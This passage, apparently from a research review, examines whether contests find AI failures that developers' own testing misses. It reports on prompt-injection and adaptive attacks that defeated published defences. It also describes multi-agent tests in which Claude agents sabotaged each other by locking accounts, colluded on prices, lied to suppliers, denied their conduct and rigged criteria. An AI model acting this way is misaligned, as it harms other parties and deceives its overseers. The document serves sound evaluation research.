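The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because they depend on how long the researchers trained each opponent. All four opponents used some form of the ring attack. The researchers also found a different trick that made the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The opponent that used this trick won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo examined more.

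The defences gave some protection. The program produced by the nine rounds beat all the earlier attackers when it could look ahead. The researchers then trained a new opponent with less than 5% of the computing used for the defender. This opponent won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096. Each defence increased the computing needed for a new attack, and stopping a known attack took much less computing than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

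The Go results suggest that defending against known attacks, such as last year's winning exploit in a competition or a saved collection of attacks, is easier than defending against new ones. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers of Gray Swan's 2025 challenge say they plan to keep their collection of attacks private and add to it through new competitions. Keeping the collection private prevents developers from training on the exact messages, and new attackers are needed to test whether a model resists anything else.

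### What holds entrants back, and what organisers can change

Contests commonly forbid entrants to attack the server or to collude. These bans protect the ranking, which Southampton's cooperating programs distorted in 2004, but they also discourage entrants from testing what a real attacker or cartel would do. Organisers can permit attacks in a separate event, where they do no damage. Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, ran *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), which asked participants to build agents that break into applications, including other AI agents. Its tasks came from publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so it tested whether agents could exploit known flaws.

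Some games give the entries few ways to interfere with each other. In the early versions of the Multi-Agent Programming Contest's city game, teams affected each other only by buying from the same shops and racing for the same jobs. For 2018 the organisers added wells, which earned points for the team that built them and which opponents could dismantle. According to Patino and colleagues, MOASEI's organisers also wanted stronger attackers after their first event, in the cybersecurity track, where they had supplied the attackers themselves.

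Small prizes limit how much work it is worth putting into finding an exploit. First prize in a 2026 contest between attacking and defending agents was $5,000, according to Berkeley RDI's *Lambda × Berkeley AgentBeats Security Arena*. A winner who put in as many hours as the Canadian student in the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest would earn at most $10 an hour.

A contest can also spread its prize money by paying for each demonstrated failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an indirect prompt injection contest that offered $200 on each challenge for the shortest message that worked. A competitor could take the prize from its holder by finding a shorter one. The five highest scorers also shared $14,000. Competitors therefore had a reason to keep searching after the first success, and someone with one good idea could earn money without winning overall. But the $200 prizes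 rewarded shorter attacks, which may be shortened versions of the same attack, rather than new kinds of attack.

Entrants also have few chances to probe the hidden tests. PokeAgent, a 2025 contest for agents that play Pokémon, allowed five submissions a day and one final entry, according to its *Official Competition Rules* (2025). A 2026 contest for coding agents allowed one submission a day. Its public score was the number of 58 programming tasks an agent solved, and *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) estimates the random variation in that score at about 1.5 tasks. To distinguish an improvement of one task from that variation, a team would need to submit the old and new versions of its agent about 18 times each, which would take about 36 days. The team can test on its own computers, but its set-up may differ from the official one without producing any error.

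Without these limits on tries, a team could fit its agent to the hidden tests. Organisers could loosen the limits for practice tasks and keep them for the final ones.

A short final can also miss a weakness that shows up rarely. Organisers can fix this by running many more games after the event, or by letting researchers train opponents against the winners. Competitors then don't have to sacrifice their own ranking to build an agent that beats the winner. The poker test took roughly two to four days on one machine for each program and set of betting rules. The Go attack needed much more computation.

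Both tests depended on access to the programs. The public could download KataGo, but the poker researchers had to ask each team for its program, which is why the 2016 winner is missing from their results. A contest can require this access in its rules. ARC Prize, which runs tests of general reasoning for AI systems, made open source code a condition of winning a prize in its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025). Logs alone are less useful because they record what an agent did against the rivals it met, not how it would respond to a new one.

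The preview competition also shows that a contest's scoring can conflict with its aims. One stated goal was to stress-test five new games and collect feedback on them. But entrants were told to complete as many levels as they could, so a team that found a shortcut through a badly designed level had more reason to use it than to report it.

A separate reward for reporting flaws would have to compete with what a team could gain by using them. Suppose an exploit raises a team's chance of winning $5,000 from 10% to 40%. Using it is worth 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500, so a $200 reward probably wouldn't persuade the team to report it. A reward below $1,500 could be enough if the team expects rivals to find the same exploit, because using it would then give less of an advantage. Organisers could also promise to let teams keep the points they have already won with a flaw if they report it.

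### AgentBeats, where entrants also supply the tests

AgentBeats, which Berkeley RDI ran in two phases ending in 2026, let outsiders decide part of what the contest would test. In the first phase, participants built tests, which the organisers call green agents. Judges selected some of them, and in the second phase participants built purple agents to take those tests. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 teams had joined by February, and its June issue reports that more than 3,400 people took part in the second phase. Sponsors contributed more than in most of the contests described so far, and the organisers offered over $1 million in prizes and resources, according to Berkeley RDI's launch notice, *Announcing*.

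Each test is an agent that sets the tasks, interprets what the other agent does and scores it. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains that a team normally has to adapt its agent to every new test. Here both sides use one common way of exchanging messages, so a team adapts its agent once and can then enter it in many tests. AgentBeats runs the agents in a clean environment and stores the scores on GitHub, which makes it easier for others to repeat a test.

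The first phase of AgentBeats rewarded outsiders for thinking about how agents fail, before the ranking began. A team that knew of a situation in which most agents break down could turn it into a test, whereas in an ordinary contest it could only avoid the situation. However, the judges chose which tests to use, and a test's author did not score points each time an agent failed it. A team that entered both phases could also gain from knowing its own test well, unless the organisers kept it from competing on that test.

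Most of the tests also gave an agent a task to do alone. The final round had ten categories of tests, such as finance, coding and web use, and only one was for multi-agent evaluation. To qualify, a team had to enter at least five tests from three categories. In May, Berkeley RDI said the organisers would favour agents that did well across many kinds of task "without benchmark-specific hardcoding or special-case lookup tables". This rule puts narrow, hand-written programs like those that won the Melting Pot Contest at a disadvantage. It also discourages entrants from building an agent around a single exploit, so a flaw in one test may attract less attention than if that test had its own prize.

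The security track came closest to putting entries under deliberate attack. It ran in March and April 2026, with 21 submitted attackers and 20 submitted defenders, plus one of each from the organisers. An attacker tries over several messages to make a defender do something harmful, such as leak personal data. *Lambda × Berkeley AgentBeats Security Arena* describes a library of more than 400 scenario specifications that participants could draw on. According to *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the organisers wrote the 21 scenarios in the final benchmark and withheld them from entrants. Eleven involve indirect prompt injection.

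An attacking entrant gains by finding a failure in another entrant's agent, so winning does not conflict with exposing weaknesses. But if its score is an average over all defenders, it may prefer an attack that beats many ordinary defenders over one that beats only the best.

The organisers ran their own attacker against their own defender 50 times in each scenario. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine. In three of those nine it never succeeded, though 50 battles are too few to show that those three are safe. Stronger attackers from outside could do better, but all the competition's attackers and defenders ran on the same language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the teams could change only the software around it.

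## How different are the entries from one another?

A contest with 21 attackers offers fewer than 21 separate chances to find a weakness if the attackers resemble each other, because the others will probably miss any flaw that one of them misses. In that case, the number of entries overstates how much of the system the competition has tested.

### What similarity costs

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a simulator has a flaw that each entrant has a 10% chance of finding. If 20 entrants search independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 88%.

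Now suppose that some flaws stand out to almost every entrant and many are nearly invisible to all of them, though the average chance is still 10%. Statisticians describe this situation with the *beta-binomial* distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. An entrant's average chance of success is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the correlation between two entrants' successes is 1 / (*a* + *b* + 1). Setting *a* = 0.233 and *b* = 2.1 gives an average of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3. The chance that none of *n* entrants finds the flaw is

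P(nobody finds it) = ∏ (*b* + *i*) / (*a* + *b* + *i*), for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1

The first factor is 2.1 / 2.333 = 0.90, the second is 3.1 / 3.333 = 0.93 and the twentieth is 0.99. The factors rise because each miss makes it more likely that the flaw is one this field tends to overlook. Multiplying all twenty gives a chance of about 0.56 that every entry misses the flaw, so the field finds it only 44% of the time.

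| Entrants | Chance of finding the flaw, independent entrants | Chance with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 65% | 36% |
| 20 | 88% | 44% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 61% |

Twenty correlated entrants do about as well as five or six independent ones. A correlated field would need more than 14,000 entrants to reach 88%.

On average, two of the 20 entrants find the flaw, whether the field is correlated or independent. But when at least one entrant finds it, the average is 4.5 entrants in the correlated field and 2.3 in the independent field. Many reports of the same flaw can therefore be a sign that the entrants are too similar.

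The result also depends on more than the correlation. Suppose that no entrant can find 73% of flaws, and that each entrant has a 37% chance of finding each of the others. The average chance is still 10% and the correlation is still 0.3, but 20 entrants together now find only 27% of flaws, and further entrants add almost nothing. Chen (2026) proves more generally, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that for groups of three or more language models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often the whole group fails together.

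### Starter code and last year's winners

Most teams in the RoboCup 2D simulation league, in which programs play football in teams of eleven, came to build on the same code. In 2010 a team called HELIOS released a library for communicating with the simulator, the source code for a basic team and an editor for formations. *Gliders2d* (2018) reports that almost 80% of the league's teams switched to this code over the next few years. *Fractals2019* (2019) reports that the share exceeded 90% by 2019.

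The 2016 champions, Gliders2016, built on the HELIOS code and added fragments from another team, MarliK. They later published a code base whose first version was identical to the HELIOS code apart from the team name. Later versions added tactics, including an offside trap and MarliK's way of blocking opponents. In 2022 Zare, Amini and colleagues described in *Cyrus2D base* how they merged the Gliders code with the newest HELIOS code and added features from their own team, Cyrus2021. A newcomer could therefore start with tactics from three or four earlier teams.

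Teams that share a code base can still differ, since each can rewrite as much of it as it likes. *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2017) also lists teams that did not use the HELIOS code, including WrightEagle and Oxsy. But any mistake in the shared library, such as a wrong estimate of where the ball is, could affect most of the league, and matches between teams that share the mistake may not reveal it.

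Copying from year to year has a similar effect. The supply-chain league of the 2025 negotiation contest kept the previous year's rules, so entrants could reuse code and technical reports from 2024. Aydoğan and colleagues report that since 2020 every finalist could beat the previous year's winner, but that this began to change in 2025. In one track, the 2024 winner still had the highest score, 1.0915, and the next three agents scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896. In the other track, only one agent beat the 2024 winner. It is unclear from the scores whether entrants stayed too close to the published agents or the game left little room for improvement.

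Entries can be similar even when no one copies code. Many of the programs in Axelrod's second tournament resembled tit for tat because the people who wrote them had read about the first tournament, and most agents in the 2002 travel game predicted hotel prices by averaging prices from the same past games.

### Similar training and small fields

Entrants who have never met can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students from two universities each write a program, without communicating with one another, from the same specification for a missile-launch decision. They ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) notes that a later analysis traced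 most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations. It also cites theoretical work that attributes such overlaps to ambiguous specifications and to programmers' shared training and reference materials.

Every entrant in a competition reads the same rules, and many learned their methods in similar courses. Ahlbrecht and colleagues say the Multi-Agent Programming Contest especially attracts students, and its organisers package each year's software for teaching. A class may enter several teams that learned the same approach from the same lecturer. The students in the 1986 experiment came from two universities, so drawing entrants from a few more institutions is unlikely to remove the problem.

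Some competitions also have too few finished entries for variety to be possible. MOASEI received one entry in 2026. Its four entries in 2025, if they had searched independently, would have had only a 34% chance of finding a flaw that each finds 10% of the time. Patino and colleagues want to provide clearer examples and starter policies to raise participation. That will probably bring in more teams but make their entries more alike, which is worthwhile for a competition with one entry but may not be for one with forty.

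### Entries built on the same few language models

Entries that run on language models may share most of their behaviour even when each team writes all its own code. The organisers of Concordia and of the AgentBeats security track required every entry to use the same model. In contests where entrants choose the model, they pick from a small number of leading ones, several of which may make the same errors.

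Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. If two models both miss 100 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60, their agreement rate is 60%.

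| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both models are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same underlying design. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. This makes competition entries more likely to share errors, because entrants who want to win will choose accurate models. Model names were also an unreliable guide to similarity. Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

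Later work has found the same pattern in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that such a group is worth is

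*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent agents. A market of ten honest agents predicted 67.6% of outcomes correctly, no better than the 70.2% that one agent got working alone.

These formulas apply to groups that average their answers. A competition needs only one entrant to find a flaw, so the more relevant figure is how often all the models fail on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and a competition can reward that model even when the majority would outvote it.

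Multiple-choice tests, however, overstate how often at least one model in a group can solve a problem, because a model can guess correctly. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%, and the gap grew as he added models. He also gave a smaller set of models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without answer options. At least one model was right on each question when the options were given, but all the models failed on the same 10 without them. An entrant looking for a flaw in a simulator has no list of options. The counts are small, though, and Chen is a single researcher at a company.

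*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000 in one benchmark. In some cases where nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, the test was at fault. Similarly, a behaviour common to all the entries in a competition can reveal a fault in the rules.

Programs written by language models also fail on the same inputs, which matters when entrants use models to write their agents. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial screening. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

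Using different models still helped. In Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues' *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions from different models by majority vote achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all the solutions. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. Contest entrants who must all use the same model and can change only the software around it are therefore probably limited to the less effective source of variety.

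None of these studies examined entries in a competition. Two agents that give the same wrong answer in a legal test may still bargain differently, especially if their designers gave them different memories and goals. Concordia's entries all used the same small model, yet their ranking changed when their partners changed. The studies provide good reason to expect entries to overlap, but they don't measure how much they overlap in a simulator.

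### Measuring variety from match results

Organisers can use match results to estimate how varied the entries are. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure called *effective diversity* for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It is calculated in three steps.

1. Play every entry against every other and record the results in a table *A*, where *A*ᵢⱼ is what entry *i* wins on average from entry *j*.
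2. Give each entry the weight *p* that it would have in Nash averaging. If there are several equilibria, use the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
3. Add up the winnings between the weighted entries, ignoring losses:

*d* = Σᵢ Σⱼ max(*A*ᵢⱼ, 0) × *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ

Consider a rock-paper-scissors contest in which two teams enter scissors:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors 1 | Scissors 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
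| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Scissors 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Scissors 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Rock's wins over the two scissors entries contribute 2 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/9. Paper's win over rock contributes 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the scissors entries' wins over paper contribute another 1/9, for a total of 1/3. Without the second scissors entry, the three weights are all 1/3 and the total is still 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the copy adds nothing to the score. The earlier contest with one rock, six scissors and two papers also scores 1/3, although it has nine entries.

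The measure has two drawbacks for finding failures. First, if one entry beats all the others, it gets all the weight and the diversity is zero, however different the losers are. Balduzzi and colleagues chose this deliberately because they were interested in variety among strong agents, not in agents that lose in new ways. But a weak entry can expose a fault in a strong one, as the Danish agents did when their clutter stalled Liverpool. Second, the measure depends on who entered. If a field contains only rock and paper, the diversity is zero because paper beats rock, and the cycle appears only when somebody submits scissors.

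The formula also does not apply to cooperative games, where organisers can instead compare the rows of the cross-play table directly. In the left-or-right matching game, two entries that always pick left have identical scores with every partner, so the second tests nothing new.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of diversity among agents. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes differences in what agents do from differences in how well they do against various opponents. Entries in a competition can behave very differently and still get similar results against the same opponents.

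Measures based on output can work before any matches take place. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare them. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves space. With *C* for compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

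(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100) / 120 ≈ 0.42. Identical texts score close to 0. The researchers also compared scrambled copies of the texts so they could remove similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

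They then checked the distances against the models' shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was weak, with a correlation of about −0.22. An organiser could use such a test to avoid choosing very similar models, but not to guarantee independent failures.

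### When sameness is realistic

If most deployed agents will run on two or three models, a contest among similar agents may resemble real conditions better than one among forty original designs. It can also expose failures that don't show up in a varied field, such as the heavy losses that copies of EarlyBidder caused one another.

Kim and colleagues simulated what happens when employers use similar models to choose applicants. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter and shut out the other 75%, even if the model didn't malfunction.

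When the researchers had each firm hire one person and let applicants choose among offers, applicants who found jobs got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the same people received most of the offers. Firms did worst under that arrangement. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

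Similar entries make a competition realistic only if they are alike in the same ways that deployed agents will be. The small models that organisers impose to keep costs equal may not be the ones that companies deploy. Similarity that comes from a starter kit is even less useful, since nobody outside the event will run that code. And even a realistic mix of today's agents can't show how an agent will fare when it meets a new design next year.

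### Ways to get a more varied field

Organisers could offer a prize for being different, for example by paying each entry according to how much the field's effective diversity falls without it. In the table above, removing paper leaves rock unbeaten, so the diversity drops from 1/3 to 0 and paper earns the full amount. Removing either scissors entry changes nothing, so neither earns a prize. In the earlier contest, such a prize would have rewarded paper even though it finished last, at least if there had been only one paper entry.

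However, entrants would look for the easiest way to score as different, just as one team found a way to herd cows without teamwork. A prize based on behaviour could attract agents that act strangely for no reason. A prize based on match results makes this harder, because an odd agent that never beats anyone usually earns nothing. But it also gives no credit to an entry that fails in an instructive way.

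Organisers can limit how many entries share a model. A cap for each company would be easy to check, but it would not always separate models that make similar mistakes, as the match between Google's and Writer's models shows. A cap based on measured similarity would be better, though harder for entrants to plan around. Either cap conflicts with rules that require all entries to use the same model for fairness. In a contest like Concordia, organisers could keep such a rule for the ranking, then rerun the entries on several other models to look for failures. This would cost teams nothing extra, and the results would show which failures come from the model and which from the agent's design.

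Organisers could add strategies that nobody currently enters by mixing archived agents into each year's field. The negotiation contest's website holds the code of every agent since 2010. Last year's winner is a useful opponent, as the 2025 results show, but older and weaker agents may do things that current teams have stopped trying. To limit copying, organisers could wait until after the next event to publish the code, though this would delay outsiders who want to trace a failure. They could also change the rules each year so that old code needs more than small adjustments, but that would make the archived agents harder to reuse as opponents.

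Researchers can also train agents to differ. Balduzzi and colleagues start with a small population, play all its members against each other and compute the equilibrium weights. They then train each agent that has any weight against the agents it already beats or ties, and add the newly trained agents to the population. They argue that training agents to fix their weaknesses would reduce variety, because rock that learns to beat paper becomes more like scissors. In two games about dividing limited resources, the method produced stronger populations than ordinary self-play. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) describes a different measure of variety and reports that, across tens of games, training with it produced less exploitable strategies than earlier methods did.

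These generated agents vary only in ways the training method can produce. They all play in the same simulator, with the actions and rewards the researchers gave them, so none would invent a student in Timisoara. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that if every agent has a trick that works against only one opponent, the method can produce a huge population of specialists. Those specialists are a poor route to a strong player, but they could be useful in a search for failures if someone has the resources to run the matches.

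## Do competitions find failures that developers' own testing misses?

Training varied opponents is also internal testing, so it does not show whether outsiders find failures that a determined developer would miss. A competition would show this if an entrant found a failure that the developers had missed despite testing for that kind of failure beforehand, and someone later reproduced it under controlled conditions. Reproducing the failure rules out one-off successes like those in Gray Swan's second contest.

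The Danish team's breakdown in the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest nearly meets all three conditions, but the team's own tests had been unintentionally slow, so the case shows only that those tests were poor. Learning whether a competition beats good internal testing would require applying both to the same system with similar effort.

### Comparing two searches of the same system

Hardly anyone has compared the failures found by competitions with those found by developers' own testing. LLMail-Inject's organisers came closest when they replayed their contest's emails on a model trained to resist prompt injection. The emails worked far more often than standard tests had suggested. But this compares a live contest with a fixed benchmark, and developers can test more rigorously than a fixed benchmark does.

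A comparison of two internal methods is a useful model for fairly comparing competitions with developers' own testing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two ways of using its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in open-source software. In one, separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code and together found 21 flaws. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, about half of them outside the code that the separate agents had searched, but used about four times as much computing as those agents. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods.

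The overlap shows how much each search missed. The cooperating group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents had found, or 57%, so it missed nine despite its much longer list. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws there were in all:

total ≈ (found by the first search × found by the second) / found by both

In the code that both methods searched, the group found about 133 flaws, so the estimated total is 21 × 133 / 12 ≈ 233. The two searches together found about 142, which leaves about 90 that neither found. The formula assumes that the searches were independent and that all flaws were equally easy to find. In practice, flaws that are easy to find with one method are usually easy to find with the other, so the true total is probably higher.

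A developer could compare a contest with its own testing in the same way, by giving a third party its list of known failures before the event and counting afterwards how many of them the contest also found. No competition described so far has published such a count.

### Twelve defences and a paid contest

The closest available comparison concerns attacks on single agents. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, examines twelve published defences against the manipulation of language models. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

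The researchers attacked each defence again with methods adapted to it, mostly programs that used feedback from failed attempts to produce better ones. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives some of their results for agents doing simulated office, messaging and travel tasks.

| Protection | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attacks | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
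|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Formatting that marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| A second run that checks the agent's actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| A separate program that screens text | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without protection. A developer who ran only those attacks would have concluded that the model needed no defence. The screening program in the last row resisted the search best on Gemini, but it cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. An attack contest would not reveal that drop, because participants earn prizes only for breaking the agent.

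The researchers also ran a prize contest with more than 500 participants, ten models and five of the defences. They did not tell participants the models' names or whether a defence was in place. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the automated search covered. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%).

The advantage came from the number of participants. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. But up to several hundred people could try each scenario, while the search had one run of at most 800 attempts. If every run independently had a 69% chance of success, three runs would succeed in 1 − 0.31³ ≈ 97% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but the researchers expect repeated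 runs to help considerably because results varied so much between runs.

Participants also put more work into some scenarios than others. In a few challenges, the share of submissions that worked rounds to 0.0%, so a smaller contest might have found no failures in them.

The contest therefore did far better than the designers' original tests and somewhat better than a strong automated search that the designers could have run themselves. The researchers noticed no entirely new strategy among the search's successful attacks. They advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, since they know them best, and then to make it easy for outsiders to try.

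People may have lost their lead over automated attackers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-Red later beat the human participants on a copy of one of Gray Swan's contests.

### What internal tests find when agents meet

No comparable study exists for interaction failures, so the best available evidence is what developers and evaluators find when they run several agents together. They publish little of this work. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines the system cards in which developers describe how they tested their models. Anderson found only one multi-agent test in them, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic ones in the card for Claude Opus 5.

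Anthropic's study is the most detailed example. In one experiment, the researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first no copy knew about the others. The agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate interference and sabotaged one another by locking accounts and shutting down programs. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use.

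Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent forced the others out or did not end. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to settle their conflict by comparing their programs' performance. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and it won.

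Another experiment separated the effect of working in a group from the ability of each agent. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and each agent also held facts the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. An ordinary competition would show the poor group decisions but not their cause, because it would not include the single-agent test.

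The same study produced collusion and congestion. Three to eight agents sold the same goods at the same cost, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched one another's prices exactly by reading a public list. In a test with a shared job queue, agents that could not coordinate flooded the system, and one run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs.

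These agents were all copies of Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claudes.

Vending-Bench Arena does mix models from different companies. Andon Labs, the company that runs it, designs the simulator and chooses the contestants, so this is internal testing even though no model developer runs it. Each agent operates a vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can. The test has exposed price cartels, but whether Claude models took part has changed from version to version:

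- In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.
- Opus 4.8 did not show this kind of behaviour after Anthropic removed some of its business training and its training to resist hostile agents, according to Anderson.
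- Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) recounts. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.
- Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part, although it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

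Only a developer could have linked the cartels to particular training, because outsiders cannot retrain the model without that training. The comparison between versions is imperfect because Opus 5.5 played four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, while Opus 5 faced other rivals. The change in behaviour may be partly due to the different rivals.

Cartels are also easy to produce when designers build a setting that encourages them. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes simulated auctions with three buyers, three sellers and a messaging channel, in which every model tested formed a cartel. The researchers chose to include the channel and could expect agents to use it, whereas the Southampton team had to invent its own way of signalling.

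Some researchers have also automated the choice of scenarios. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) describes a society of 100 simulated agents of eight types, such as finance and health agents. A language model writes a difficult scenario for one or more of them, and a second model decides whose turn it is and what each agent believes. Several judges then score each agent from −2 (unsafe) to 2 (safe), and the lowest score counts. The first model uses a summary of each agent's weaknesses to write the next scenario.

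The researchers ran 100 rounds for each combination of tested model, scenario-writing model and way of using past results. At least one agent behaved unsafely in 7% to 16% of scenarios when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 27% to 82% when they ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The wide range for the newer model shows how much the result depends on which model writes the scenarios. When Amazon's Nova Lite wrote them, learning from past results also made the scenarios more alike. In one experiment, a measure of shared wording rose from 0.60 to 0.85. The method can therefore produce many versions of the same test, just as attackers in a contest reuse messages that work. Its failure rates also count any unsafe act by any agent, so they do not separate failures that need several agents from those that one agent would produce alone.

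In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that many of its agents, which it had meant to work separately during security tests, had coordinated through unintended channels and attacked another company. Contests between independently built agents do not reproduce the condition in which this coordination arose, with many agents from one developer.

### Which method finds which kind of failure

The table combines these results with those of the earlier competitions. An empty category means that the method, as researchers have used it so far, is unlikely to reveal that kind of failure.

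| Method | Agent defects | Interaction failures | Rule flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of known attacks | Misses many: 0% success on GPT-5 Mini, where adaptive search reached 75% | – | – |
| Automated adaptive attacks | Finds most: 20 of 29 shared scenarios in a single run each | – | Can exploit errors in automatic judging |
| Paid attack contest | Found a way to break the agent in all 29 | – | Participants exploit errors in judging |
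| Internal simulation with several agents | Lying to suppliers, refusing refunds | Cartels, sabotage, flooded queues, poor group decisions | Only if the designers vary the right rule |
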